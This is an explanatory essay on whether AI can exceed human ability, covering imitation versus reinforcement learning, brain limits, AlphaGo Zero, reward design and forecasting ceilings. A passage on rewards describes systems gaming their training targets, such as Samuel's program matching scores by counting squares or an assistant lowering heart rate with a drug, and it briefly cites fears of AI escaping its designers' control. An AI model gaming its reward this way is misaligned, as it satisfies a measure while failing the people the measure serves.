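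### Animals and ghosts

Richard Sutton, the critic of human data, thinks that language models are unlike anything in nature. In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, he said that animals learn by trying things and seeing what happens, and that nobody shows a squirrel the correct action for each situation. He thinks that anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence, because language is a thin layer on top. On this view, developers have copied language without the animal intelligence that supports it.

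Patel objected that children imitate the people around them. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who studies how skills pass from one generation to the next. An Arctic hunter has to know how to make bait, find a seal and prepare the meat safely. No individual could work all of this out alone, so young hunters have to copy their elders, perhaps adding small improvements. Sutton accepted the account but regarded such imitation as a small addition to trial-and-error learning. The disagreement matters here because language models learn from culture, the part of human ability that natural selection didn't directly build.

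Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, responded to the interview on 1 October in an essay called *Animals vs Ghosts*. In the version that MarketNews republished, he agreed with Sutton that animals don't learn from supervised examples in the strict sense. An animal may watch a demonstration, but no other animal moves its muscles for it, whereas in supervised training the developers specify the output directly.

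Karpathy drew a different conclusion from this. He pointed out that animals don't start from nothing either. A newborn zebra can run within minutes, which it could never learn by twitching its muscles at random, so evolution must have supplied much of the ability in advance. Developers can't rerun evolution, and Karpathy sees pretraining on internet text as a crude substitute for it. He calls the resulting models ghosts and describes them as "a kind of statistical distillation of humanity's documents" (quoted by lnebres in *speaking with ghosts*). They are a different kind of intelligence from animals, although he thinks developers could make them more animal-like over time.

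Patel questioned the comparison between pretraining and evolution when he interviewed Karpathy later that month. According to thezvi's summary in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Patel argued that evolution has to compress everything into DNA, so it mainly passes on a way of acquiring knowledge. The human genome has about three billion letters, far too few to store what an adult knows. Pretraining, however, puts a great deal of knowledge into the model itself. Karpathy agreed that DNA contains learning algorithms, but said the aim was to build something useful, not an animal.

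Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, had made a related criticism in *Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023). He was responding to the prediction that an AI system's abilities will suddenly leap ahead, as human abilities did, and escape its designers' control. Pope objected that evolution shaped the brain's structure and the way it learns, whereas AI training directly adjusts the weights that hold the model's knowledge. Each person had to acquire skills and knowledge within a lifetime, and most of that learning died with them until culture became good at preserving it. Pope attributes the rapid rise in human abilities to this change, so he doesn't expect AI to make the same kind of leap merely because humans did.

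Training is also closer to learning within a lifetime than to evolution in the amount of computation it uses. If a simple model of a neuron is good enough, 10^26 operations could simulate about 1,600 human brains for 20 years each. With electrically realistic neurons, the same number of operations could simulate about one. Repeating evolution would take at least a quadrillion times as many, by the corrected estimate. This makes it harder to treat a single training run as equivalent to a billion years of selection, although similar amounts of computation don't prove that two processes work in the same way.

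If Pope is right that pretraining resembles learning within a lifetime, the closer counterpart of fitness is the standard by which developers choose between network designs and training methods, not the pretraining target. Suppose a company trains small models with 20 different designs, keeps the one that scores best on a set of tasks, and uses it for a much larger model. The company is selecting a learner, as evolution did, but for performance on those tasks rather than number of offspring. The premise about direct rewards can therefore still hold despite Pope's objection, provided the tasks measure what the developers want.

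What the chosen learner acquires still depends on its experience. A child with an excellent brain who never heard about fractions would probably not reinvent all of mathematics, and a well-designed network that learns only from imitation could still pick up mistakes that everyone shares. The selection argument is a reason to think that better learners than the human brain are possible, but it doesn't establish whether human writing alone contains enough for such a learner to outperform the people who wrote it.

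## Which limits of the human brain apply to machines

A human brain has to run on food, fit inside a head and learn everything within one lifetime. These limits persisted under natural selection because relaxing them would have left our ancestors with fewer offspring overall. Most of these limits don't apply to computers, which are instead limited mainly by power supply, how fast data can move through memory, and cost.

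### Energy and size

An adult brain weighs about 1.4 kg, or 2% of the body, but uses about 20% of the oxygen that a resting person consumes, according to *Synapses*. That is 49 millilitres a minute, enough to provide roughly 16 watts of power. A chimpanzee's brain uses only 9% to 13% of the animal's resting energy, as *The uniqueness of the human brain* reports. The share is much higher in human children, exceeding 60% at the age when connections between neurons form fastest, according to *From fossils to mind*. The brain also needs a continuous supply of oxygen, because people lose consciousness about 15 seconds after the heart stops and neurons start to die within minutes.

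A computer's owners can run it on more power if they pay for the electricity and cooling. They can also switch it off for a year and restart it from the same state.

Popular accounts often attribute the limits of human intelligence to the birth canal. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, a chapter of a 2011 online book, describes the human level as an accident of things like slow neurons and the size of skull that fits through a primate's birth canal. A large-brained baby needs a roomy birth canal, but walking upright favours a compact pelvis. The anthropologist Sherwood Washburn had earlier named this conflict the "obstetrical dilemma". He thought humans solved it by giving birth early, while the baby's head was still small enough to fit.

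The main rival explanation is metabolic. Dunsworth and colleagues proposed that birth begins when the foetus needs more energy than its mother can supply. They put her ceiling at about 2.1 times her resting energy use before pregnancy, based on one study of 12 women. In *Take it to the limit*, Cordey, Webb and Haeusler (2023) pooled 12 studies covering 303 women. Average energy use exceeded the proposed ceiling in four of the studies, and across all 12 it kept rising until birth. They calculated that a foetus would have to weigh 4.9 kg at 40 weeks to reach the ceiling. They conclude that the mother's energy supply isn't the main factor in how long pregnancy lasts.

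The birth canal explanation has held up better but has become more complicated. Grunstra, Betti and colleagues (2023), in *There is an obstetrical dilemma*, argue that walking is only one of several pressures on the pelvis. A wider canal also makes pelvic floor disorders more likely, and these could be fatal in the past. *Insights into Neanderthal development, childbirth, and locomotion* supports this argument, because the pelvises of Neanderthal and modern women are very similar in the parts that matter for birth but differ in those that matter for walking. Walking may still matter somewhat, since *Organ Size and Metabolic Rate Co‐Vary with Dimensions of the Obstetric Pelvis* cites British health data that link wider canals to a slower walking pace.

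But both explanations are about newborns, and the popular claim is about adults. As Cordey and colleagues note, a newborn's brain is 28% the size of its mother's, so most of its growth happens after birth, when the pelvis can't restrict it. The canal could still limit adult brains indirectly, if a larger adult brain has to start out larger. Even then, a larger brain wouldn't guarantee more intelligence. Long-finned pilot whales have about 37 billion neurons in the neocortex, the outer layer that handles much of perception and thought, compared with about 20 billion in people. These figures come from *Brain Efficiency*, a 2022 essay by Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience.

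Designers can make a computer as large as a warehouse, but its parts then have to exchange data. Genewein and colleagues warn that as models grow, moving data between memory and processors, or between machines, can take longer than the calculations.

### Speed, memory and learning

Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 100 metres a second, and neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second. Cannell estimates that computers are about a million times faster in both respects. A brain recognises an object in a second or less, which allows time for perhaps a hundred steps in sequence. It can do this in so few steps only because billions of neurons work at once.

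Language models don't think a million times faster than people, because each word takes them billions of calculations. Their speed is often limited more by how fast the chip can read its memory than by how fast it can calculate. Suppose a model has 200 billion one-byte weights and uses all of them for every token. If the chip's memory can deliver 4 trillion bytes a second, the model can write at most 20 tokens a second for one user, however fast the chip can multiply. Spreading the weights over several chips can raise that rate, but it costs more.

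People can hold only a few things in mind at a time. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put the number at seven, plus or minus two, but later estimates are nearer four. Experts get round this limit by treating a familiar pattern as one item, and anyone can write things down. A language model can have whole books available at once. *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) calculates that someone who reads two books a week for 70 years would read 7,280. A model that took in one book a second would need about two hours. Genewein and colleagues list very long inputs among the things today's models still handle poorly, though, so it might not use them all well.

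Human brains keep maturing for years after birth, and a surgeon may be well over 30 before operating without supervision. Training a model takes far more text than any child hears, but developers have to do it only once. However, most models don't keep learning from their work as a surgeon does, because their weights stay fixed after training.

Most of a surgeon's skill is lost when the surgeon dies, because people can pass on what they know only through speech, writing and demonstration. Speech carries about 39 bits a second in each of 17 languages, according to research cited in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026). *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) finds only 13 bits a second for English conversation, because it leaves out what a listener could already guess about the next word from context. Cannell estimates that a brain's connections store about 10^15 bits, which would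 take about 800,000 years to recite at 39 bits a second.

GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, and at 16 bits each, a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy them all in under five minutes. The copy would include abilities that nobody knows how to put into words. People can't copy what a brain stores in this way, although much of it would be useless to anyone else, such as how to balance on one particular pair of legs.

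### Better, faster or more numerous

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital intelligence, all of which grow with more computing power. Only some of them improve a single system's work.

| Advantage | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|
| Faster input and output | Speed, and quality when there is too much material for a person to read |
| Faster internal processing | Speed, and quality when longer thought improves the answer |
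| Larger working memory and better memorisation | Quality |
| Freedom to move to other hardware | How long a system lasts, and how easily it can be upgraded |
| Exact copying | Number |
| Sharing of experience | Quality, if the copies have learned different things |

Speed can improve the quality of answers when a machine can use the extra time to search through possible solutions. The chess model Allie played much better when it explored possible continuations before each move. But someone who knows no Hungarian can't translate a Hungarian poem by thinking about it for longer. Genewein and colleagues note that giving today's models more time to think stops helping fairly soon.

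Shared experience could matter more. Suppose 1,000 copies of a model each spend a day repairing a different kind of software fault. Developers can then train one model on all the records, which amount to nearly three years of daily practice. However, a record may leave out something the copy relied on when choosing a repair, and a model trained on it may then learn the wrong thing.

### Groups of human-level systems

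Genewein and colleagues argue that a large group of AI systems could outperform people even if no single system ever became better than a capable person at anything. They compare this to a research institute, which can solve problems that none of its members could solve alone. They doubt that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running far faster than a person, would fall short of superintelligence.

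Such a group could also grow much faster than a human one. Keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s, and training that many people takes years. A company could start 18 times as many copies of an AI researcher within hours if it diverted computers from other work, or within weeks if it had to install new ones. Communication would also be easier, because an AI running a large firm could exchange messages with every worker, whereas a human in that position hears directly from only a few people. The firm would therefore need fewer layers of management.

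Cost would limit the size of the group at first. Genewein and colleagues assume that the cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, because computing gets about 1.5 times cheaper and better software cuts the computation needed to about a third. Suppose 10,000 human-level systems cost $100,000 each to run for a year, or $1 billion in total. After *n* years, the same work would cost

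$1 billion / 4ⁿ

At that rate, the cost for the whole group would fall to about $244,000 after six years, or $24 per system, and to about $950 after ten. Most of the fall would have to come from software, since cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of only about 58 over the decade. The trend could end sooner, and Genewein and colleagues add that more advanced systems might need much more computation than today's.

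Some work can't be divided among workers. Ten thousand systems can check a million lines of code for known faults by taking 100 lines each, but they can't split up a long proof in which every step depends on the one before. If a project needs 100 days of work and 20 of those days are steps that must be done in sequence, no number of workers can finish it in under 20 days, so a group is at most five times as fast as one worker. Faster workers can shorten those 20 days, except for any time taken by real-world experiments.

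Adding workers also doesn't help when none of them has the necessary idea, just as a vote among chess players can't supply knowledge they all lack. Copies of one model are an extreme case, since they share the same knowledge and tend to make the same mistakes. Human organisations benefit from people with different training. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether copies that differ only in their instructions would provide the same benefit.

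### Is the brain already near the limit?

In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell argues that the brain is about as efficient as any conventional learning machine can be on 10 watts. He starts from the Landauer limit, the least energy that a computer must turn into heat when it erases one bit:

E = *kT* ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature this comes to about 0.02 electronvolts. Cannell says that real devices need up to 1 electronvolt per bit to avoid errors, and that ordinary wires lose a similar amount for every nanometre a signal travels. On these assumptions, the brain's wiring needs between 0.1 and 1 watt, and its synapses, the connections between neurons, need about the same. A brain using 10 watts is therefore within a factor of roughly ten of the limit.

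Cannell explains the brain's size and slowness in the same way. A brain that used the same power at a tenth of the radius would heat up to about 900 °C without active cooling. Running a brain at a computer's speed of a billion cycles a second would take about 10 megawatts. He infers that machines will have used up most of the possible gains in hardware efficiency by the time they match the brain, so he expects gradual progress beyond the human level instead of a sudden leap. His argument is about the pace of progress, and he has denied believing that AI can't go far beyond people. He also accepts that brains are very inefficient at tasks such as multiplying large numbers.

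*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a 2023 reply to Cannell, disputes his physics. It argues that a computer could in principle recover most of the energy it uses to represent a bit, and that moving a bit requires no minimum energy. A hard drive drifting through space, for example, carries its data any distance without using energy. The remaining obstacles are engineering problems, which future inventors might solve with technology such as superconducting wires. Cannell answered that he had meant conventional computers, which can't recover this energy, and agreed that he should say so more carefully. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert, a physicist, similarly expects the way neurons transmit signals to be very far from the theoretical limits.

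Even if Cannell is right about efficiency, a limit on work per watt doesn't limit how many watts a machine can use. An airliner uses far more energy than a bird but crosses the Atlantic faster. By Cannell's own estimate, 1,000 graphics chips from 2021 could hold one brain-sized network in memory and run 1,000 copies of it, at a kilowatt or less per copy. A one-gigawatt data centre could therefore run a million copies. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* calls an energy cost of $2,000 a year per system "nothing" for a machine that can do a person's job. Cannell objects that factories can't quickly make ten times as many chips, but this too affects the pace of progress more than the level machines eventually reach.

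Engineers can also relax constraints that animals can't. A brain has to stay near 37 °C and lose its heat through the blood, whereas engineers can spread chips over a large building or cool them with liquid nitrogen. One such advantage is enough for computers to outperform brains, if it's large enough.

If Cannell's limit holds and no computer can do a brain's work on less than 16 watts, each of the 10,000 systems would use at least 140 kilowatt-hours or so a year, which would cost about $14 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The cost of running the whole group would have to stop falling fourfold each year soon after the sixth year, when it reached the minimum of about $140,000 a year.

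### Could a narrow channel be useful?

Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher, thinks the brain's limited ability to communicate may help it. As Genewein and colleagues summarise his argument, people can process far more information than they can communicate, so they have to build compact internal models of the world and of one another. A doctor who tells a colleague "heart failure" conveys hundreds of details in two words, but only because they both understand the concept. A computer that can send the patient's entire record has less need for such concepts. Lawrence suggests that machines that can share so much information may never learn to form deep abstractions, or may form very different ones.

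The human channel is limited mainly by its output. Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses take in about a billion bits a second, while behaviour puts out about 10. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the output figure counts only choices that change the result. A typist who produces ten characters a second, at about one bit each, reaches 10 bits a second, and pressing a key harder adds no information. Critics cited in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* object that this leaves out the unconscious control of movement, which may carry most of the information a person processes. This objection does little to weaken Lawrence's argument, which is about communication.

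Language models learn from text that has already passed through the narrow channel of human communication, and they seem able to reason with the abstractions it contains. Genewein and colleagues think it is unclear whether that is enough. Models are also under some pressure to find compact descriptions, because a network has too few weights to memorise all its training text. If a narrow channel turned out to be essential, designers could build one in, for example by training two networks to solve problems together while exchanging only a few bits about each problem.

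## The case that learning from results removes the ceiling

Even a computer without the brain's limits needs a programmer, and people naturally doubt that a program could do more than its author knew how to ask for. Ada Lovelace raised this doubt in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform," she wrote, in a note that *Ada Lovelace* (2012) reprints. She thought the engine couldn't originate anything. But in the longer extract in Libarynth's *The Analytical Engine*, she expected it to help science indirectly, because people would see formulas in a new light after putting them into a form the engine could use.

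A century later, Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, replied that Lovelace had no reason to credit the machines of her day with originality, but that this didn't rule it out (Turing, 1950). He added that machines often surprised him, because people who know a set of rules don't see all their consequences at once. For example, you can know the rules of chess without knowing the best first move.

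Turing also replied that a machine could learn. He suggested writing a program that resembles a child's mind and then teaching it, partly with reward and punishment signals that make it more or less likely to repeat what it has just done. The teacher would often have little idea of what was going on inside the machine. The designer would write the rules for learning but not the resulting behaviour.

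Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, built a program of this kind for checkers (draughts). He reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) that a computer could learn to play better than its programmer after only 8 or 10 hours of play. His program scored a position by adding up weighted features, such as how freely each side could move. It then looked at least three moves ahead and scored the positions it might reach. If its first score differed from the score after looking ahead, it adjusted the weights to bring the two closer.

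Samuel drew up a list of 38 features, and the program chose 16 at a time and set their weights itself. Two versions of the program, Alpha and Beta, played each other. Alpha kept changing its weights, while Beta kept the same ones for a whole game and copied Alpha's if Alpha won. After the first 28 games, the program was approaching the level of "a better-than-average player".

Lovelace's remark is still true of this program in one sense, since Samuel ordered it to learn, but that order didn't limit how well it could play. The statistician I. J. Good (1962) wrote that the cliché about computers doing only what people program them to do was becoming less convincing, and gave checkers as one of his reasons. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener made the more careful claim that machines can outperform people at a task without being more intelligent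 than people.

### Imitation and reward as targets

Whether a learning machine stops at the level of its teachers depends on its training target. The two main targets look like this:

Imitation: choose *π* to minimise E[*D*(*π*_human, *π*)]

Reinforcement learning: choose *π* to maximise E[*R*]

Here *π* is the model's policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation, and *π*_human is the demonstrators' policy. *D* measures the distance between the two and is zero only when they match. *R* is the reward, and E is the average over situations or attempts. A perfect score on the first target requires copying the demonstrators exactly, so any departure counts as an error, even if it is an improvement. The second target doesn't include *π*_human.

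In a hypothetical game with three moves, a player either takes or waits on each move. Taking earns one point and waiting earns nothing, but a player who waits all three times gets 10 points. If human players take 90% of the time, perhaps because few of them have ever seen the bonus, they score 2.71 points on average, almost all of it from taking.

A perfect imitator also averages 2.71. At a temperature near zero it always takes, so it avoids the occasional pointless wait and its score rises to 3. Lowering the temperature can't raise the score to 10, because waiting three times is rare in the data. A model that waited 99% of the time would average 9.7 points, but its prediction penalty would be 4.15 per move, compared with 0.33 for the perfect imitator, so imitation training would push it back towards taking.

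Reinforcement learning can find the bonus but may not. A learner that starts by choosing at random waits three times, and so gets the bonus, in one game out of eight. Games that begin with a wait average 3.5 points and games that begin with a take average 2, so training makes it wait more often. A learner that starts with the human habits gets the bonus only once in 1,000 games. Games that begin with a wait then average 1.9 points, against 2.8 for those that begin with a take, so the learner may stop waiting before it finds the bonus. Reward removes the ceiling that imitation imposes, but the learner still has to try the better strategy often enough to discover it.

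### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

The best-known test of these ideas used Go, a game in which two players place stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines to surround territory. In DeepMind's first AlphaGo program, one network learned from human games to predict experts' moves and then improved through reinforcement learning. A second learned to predict who would win when the first played against itself. During a match, the program searched possible continuations, using the first network to choose moves worth exploring and the second to judge the positions they led to. In March 2016 a version of AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

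The next program, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described in 2017 how it learned from random play:

1. In each position, a single network gives a probability for every move and an estimate of who will win.
2. A search guided by the network runs 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds, and produces new move probabilities. These usually favour much stronger moves than the network's own.
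3. The program chooses its moves from the search's probabilities, playing both sides until the game ends and the rules determine the winner.
4. Training brings the network's move probabilities closer to the search's, and its estimates closer to the actual result. The improved network then guides the next round of searches.

Leaving out a small term that discourages large weights, the training target is to minimise

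(*z* − *v*)² − Σₐ *q*ₐ log *p*ₐ

where *z* is the result (+1 for a win and −1 for a loss), *v* is the network's estimate of it, *p*ₐ is the network's probability for move *a*, and *q*ₐ is the search's. The second part is the same kind of prediction penalty that pretraining uses, with the search in place of a human writer. AlphaGo Zero therefore also learned by imitation, but it imitated its own play after further thought, which improved as the network did.

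After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero played the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol and won by 100 games to 0. Not all of this was due to learning without human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. When Silver and colleagues trained different network designs on the same games, two improvements in design added roughly 600 rating points each. (A lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games.)

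AlphaGo Master had the same network design and learning method as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and used some hand-chosen features. In January 2017 it beat leading professionals 60–0 in online games, so starting from human data hadn't limited it to human level. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, then beat Master 89–11.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. It learned to predict the players' moves and the winner, with very little weight on the winner. This network matched professionals' moves 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network, but the self-taught program was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. The self-taught network was also better at predicting who would win professional games, with an error of 0.177 against 0.207, though a sentence in the paper's main text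 reverses this comparison.

This experiment somewhat understates what imitation can do, because the human-trained network learned from amateur games. One trained on professional games might have played better. AlphaGo Zero's strength also depends heavily on search. The larger version was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, which is lower than the 2015 version of AlphaGo.

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered corner sequences that professionals had used for years, and later chose previously unknown variations over them. It also learned in a different order from people. Beginners soon learn about ladders, long chases in which one player keeps threatening to capture the other's stones, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training.

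### The era of experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton think that AI in general should learn in this way. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they accept that imitating people can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level. But they argue that imitation alone probably can't produce superhuman ability in many important subjects, because theorems and technologies that nobody has thought of aren't in the data. They also expect the best human data to run out. Experience, the data a system generates by acting and observing the results, doesn't run out and can become more demanding as the system improves.

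They want AI agents to learn continuously over months or years, whereas a chatbot typically carries little from one conversation to the next. The agents would act through software and sensors as well as in dialogue, and would plan by predicting the effects of their actions. Their rewards would come from those effects.

Silver and Sutton explain why the source of the reward matters by distinguishing between judging a proposal and measuring its consequences. An expert who reads a cake recipe can only predict whether the cake will be good, while someone who eats the cake can report whether it was. A system that learns from the expert's ratings will never settle on a delicious recipe that the expert underrates, but one that learns from the eaters' reports can. Both rewards come from people, so the important difference is whether the person judges before or after the result.

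Silver and Sutton also argue that a system trained on the human reasoning of 1,000 years ago might have explained a physical event in religious terms, and one trained on the reasoning of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People had to make predictions, run experiments and revise their ideas to get past each way of thinking. Warren and Marshall likewise discovered the ulcer bacterium by examining patients' stomachs.

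Their main recent example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind mathematics program. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated about 100 million more by working with a proof checker. In 2024 it became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

The claim that imitation probably can't go beyond human knowledge is weaker than the claim that experience can. The blogger bturtel makes a similar argument, and a commenter replied that existing data almost certainly contain patterns that nobody has found. A better learner could therefore go somewhat beyond human knowledge in every field before needing new observations. The earlier example of Brahe's journal supports the commenter, because the motion of Mars it recorded followed laws that Brahe hadn't discovered.

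Sutton went further in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. According to Jin's (2026) report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, he said that models trained mainly on human data have no goals and can't check for themselves what is true. They are trained to behave like people, without a reward that would show whether the behaviour was any good. If such a model writes that a bridge can carry 40 tonnes, the text it learned from may support or contradict the claim, but its training doesn't test the claim against the bridge itself.

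This is a fair description of pretraining, but current language models also learn from proof checkers and software tests. Silver and Sutton themselves cited a reasoning model by the Chinese company DeepSeek as an early success of learning from self-generated data. But Sutton also objects that language models stop learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and his former student Javed argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it will always be approximate. The agent therefore has to keep correcting that picture, which a model can't do if its weights stay fixed after its release.

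Sutton left his previous company that month to found Oak Lab with Javed. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him calling current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient". Hu (2026) reports that in another of his talks in Shanghai, he admitted that his own proposed design can't be built yet and that AGI might take another 5, 10 or even 20 years.

### What games provide

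Samuel chose checkers partly because it has a definite goal and known rules. He said that many economically important problems lack known rules. Go also has a definite goal and known rules, and AlphaGo Zero depended on them. Its designers gave it the rules, including which moves are legal and how to score finished games, and a network suited to the board's grid.

Exact rules let a program get more feedback than wins and losses alone provide. Turing wrote that if rewards and punishments are a teacher's only way of communicating, the pupil can't receive more information than the number of them. He imagined a child who had to learn a poem by guessing the words, with a blow for every wrong guess. At one bit each, AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million wins and losses come to only about 600 kilobytes. Its search provided much more detailed feedback, a set of target probabilities for every position, because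 the program could use the rules to work out exactly what position each move would produce. A company considering a price rise has no such rules for how its customers will react.

Failing at a game also takes little time. If each of those 4.9 million attempts had been a day-long experiment, running them one after another would have taken about 13,400 years. Laboratories can run experiments in parallel, and simulations can replace some of them, but Silver and Sutton accept that a new drug will still need trials in patients. They think such delays may slow AI's self-improvement.

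A learner also has to succeed occasionally before it can learn from reward. In Go, even random play produces wins, because every game has a winner. But if a theorem's only short proof has 20 characters, each of which could be any of 50 symbols, random typing would find it about once in 10^34 attempts. Human data can get a learner to its first successes, which may be why AlphaProof started from human proofs while AlphaGo Zero needed no human games. But human data can also make the best strategy hard to find, as human habits did in the three-move game. Researchers still disagree about how far reinforcement learning takes language models beyond what they learned in pretraining.

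### Rewards as human designs

Designers who don't know how to do a task still have to decide what to reward, and learning improves performance on that target whether or not it is the right one. Samuel set his checkers program to score a position higher when it had more pieces than its opponent. He noted that reversing the sign of this term would make the program play "give-away" checkers, in which players try to lose their pieces, and that it would get better at this with practice.

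Samuel also noticed that a program could meet its training target without learning to play. His program adjusted its scoring so that its score for the current position matched its score after looking ahead. A program that counted the squares on the board would match perfectly, because that number never changes. Samuel prevented this by requiring the score to include the piece count.

The same problem affects the rewards that Silver and Sutton propose. They suggest that a health assistant could learn from measurements such as resting heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. A drug that slows the heart would improve the heart rate measurement without making anyone fitter. A language tutor that learns from exam results might teach students little beyond how to pass the exam.

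Silver and Sutton's answer is to let users correct the reward. A second network would combine the measurements into a score, and users' satisfaction reports would gradually change how it combines them. If the assistant's advice lowered your heart rate but left you exhausted, you would complain, and heart rate would count for less. A small amount of human feedback could then guide a large amount of learning from measurements. They compare this to how people set goals for one another and change them when someone exploits them, and they concede that the method doesn't guarantee a perfect result.

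This brings back human judgement, but it's more useful here because people judge how they feel rather than which treatment is best. You don't need to know any medicine to report that you feel exhausted, so the assistant could still find treatments that no doctor would have suggested. But you can only report what you notice. If a treatment makes people feel better now and damages their kidneys over 20 years, training on their satisfaction will reinforce it for most of that time. Measuring kidney function would help, if someone thought to include it.

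### Beyond mathematics and code

Reinforcement learning had some successes outside board games before language models became dominant. Silver and Sutton list poker, video games, solving a Rubik's cube with a robot hand, and cooling data centres. DeepMind reported in 2016 that it had cut Google's data-centre cooling bill by 40%. Most of these systems learned in a simulator with a precise reward, and Silver and Sutton admit that the approach did not extend to open-ended real-world problems.

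Since then, developers have extended checkable rewards mainly to work done on a computer. Programming was an early case, because a model can run its code and get the result. Silver and Sutton also point to newer agents that operate a computer through the same interface as a person. Many of these agents' tasks leave a result that software can check. For example, if the task is to book a meeting room for Tuesday, a program can check the calendar for the booking, but it can't as easily check whether the meeting was useful.

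Some research can be scored too. In the weak-to-strong experiment, for example, the AI agents could submit every attempt to a server for scoring, though the methods they found were less reliable on other tasks.

Silver and Sutton's 2025 essay proposes possible reward signals for health, education and climate but reports no results in those areas. Investors are willing to fund the idea. Silver has left DeepMind to found a company called Ineffable Intelligence, whose first funding round was reportedly about $1 billion, according to *Era of Experience* (2026).

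Researchers who train models disagree about how much this gap matters. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, asked three of them in September what technical obstacle could still prevent superintelligence by 2036. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra said models might excel at everything that people turn into a test or a training environment, but be held back by a persistent gap between those environments and real work. He thought this unlikely, because he already sees models apply what they learn through reinforcement learning to other tasks. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, was more struck by the places where models have poor judgement or can't check their own work well enough. He said these weak points hold up the rest of a project, so a model that writes far more code than a person still doesn't make that person 100 times as productive.

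## The case that some tasks leave little room above human performance

Even a machine that learns from results and runs on as much electricity as its owners will pay for can't outperform people at a task they already do perfectly, such as playing noughts and crosses. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that few real-world tasks leave AI as much room to outperform people as chess did.

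### People with tools

Kapoor and Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, point out that human ability isn't fixed by biology. People today differ little from their distant ancestors in body or brain, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Kapoor and Narayanan count AI as another such tool, so they compare it with people who use AI, and they see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than those people.

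This comparison could hold no matter how good AI became. Anyone who has the AI can pass on its answer, so every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the person using it. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply written about a year later, makes this objection and supports it with the history of chess. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov argued for years that a person and a program together could beat the strongest program alone. According to the reply, the person no longer added anything by about 2013. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that a chess player with a program can now hardly do better than defer to it.

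Their claim can be tested if people get only ordinary tools, and two of their predictions come close to such a test. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams with simple automated tools. They also predict that it won't outperform them at persuading others to act against their own interests. They expect both tasks to have a high "irreducible error", the error that chance would leave even with the best possible method, and they think people are already close to it.

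Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. A forecaster's methods can improve even when chance leaves almost no room for a better score, so this need not be a contradiction, although the reply treats it as one. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, a later piece written with the team behind the *AI 2027* scenario, Kapoor (2025) expects AI to reach the top of existing benchmarks by 2028 but to keep failing at some routine real-world tasks until at least 2029. That would be a limit on AI's reliability, since people who did those tasks well would show that better performance is possible.

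### What chance leaves to gain

The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, shows how chance creates a ceiling. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

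The term *q*(1 − *q*) on the right-hand side comes from chance, and (*p* − *q*)² comes from the forecaster's error. Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of winning an election. A perfect forecaster says 70% and has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. Someone who says 60% has an expected score of 0.22, and someone who says 50% has 0.25. If the best people are already within ten percentage points of the true probability, no machine can improve on their expected score by more than 0.01.

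Such a small advantage is also hard to detect. If the candidate loses, which happens 30% of the time, the person who said 60% scores better than the perfect forecaster. The expected gap would match a 95% margin of error only after about 320 independent questions like this one.

Chess and Go involve no chance once play begins, so a much better player can win every game, as AlphaGo Zero did against the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that humans lose to computers at chess because they think too slowly, and that few other tasks need such fast calculation. But speed doesn't explain every wide margin. Researchers predicting protein structure had computers and plenty of time, yet *AI is not normal technology* points out that accuracy had levelled off at about 40% before AlphaFold reached about 90%.

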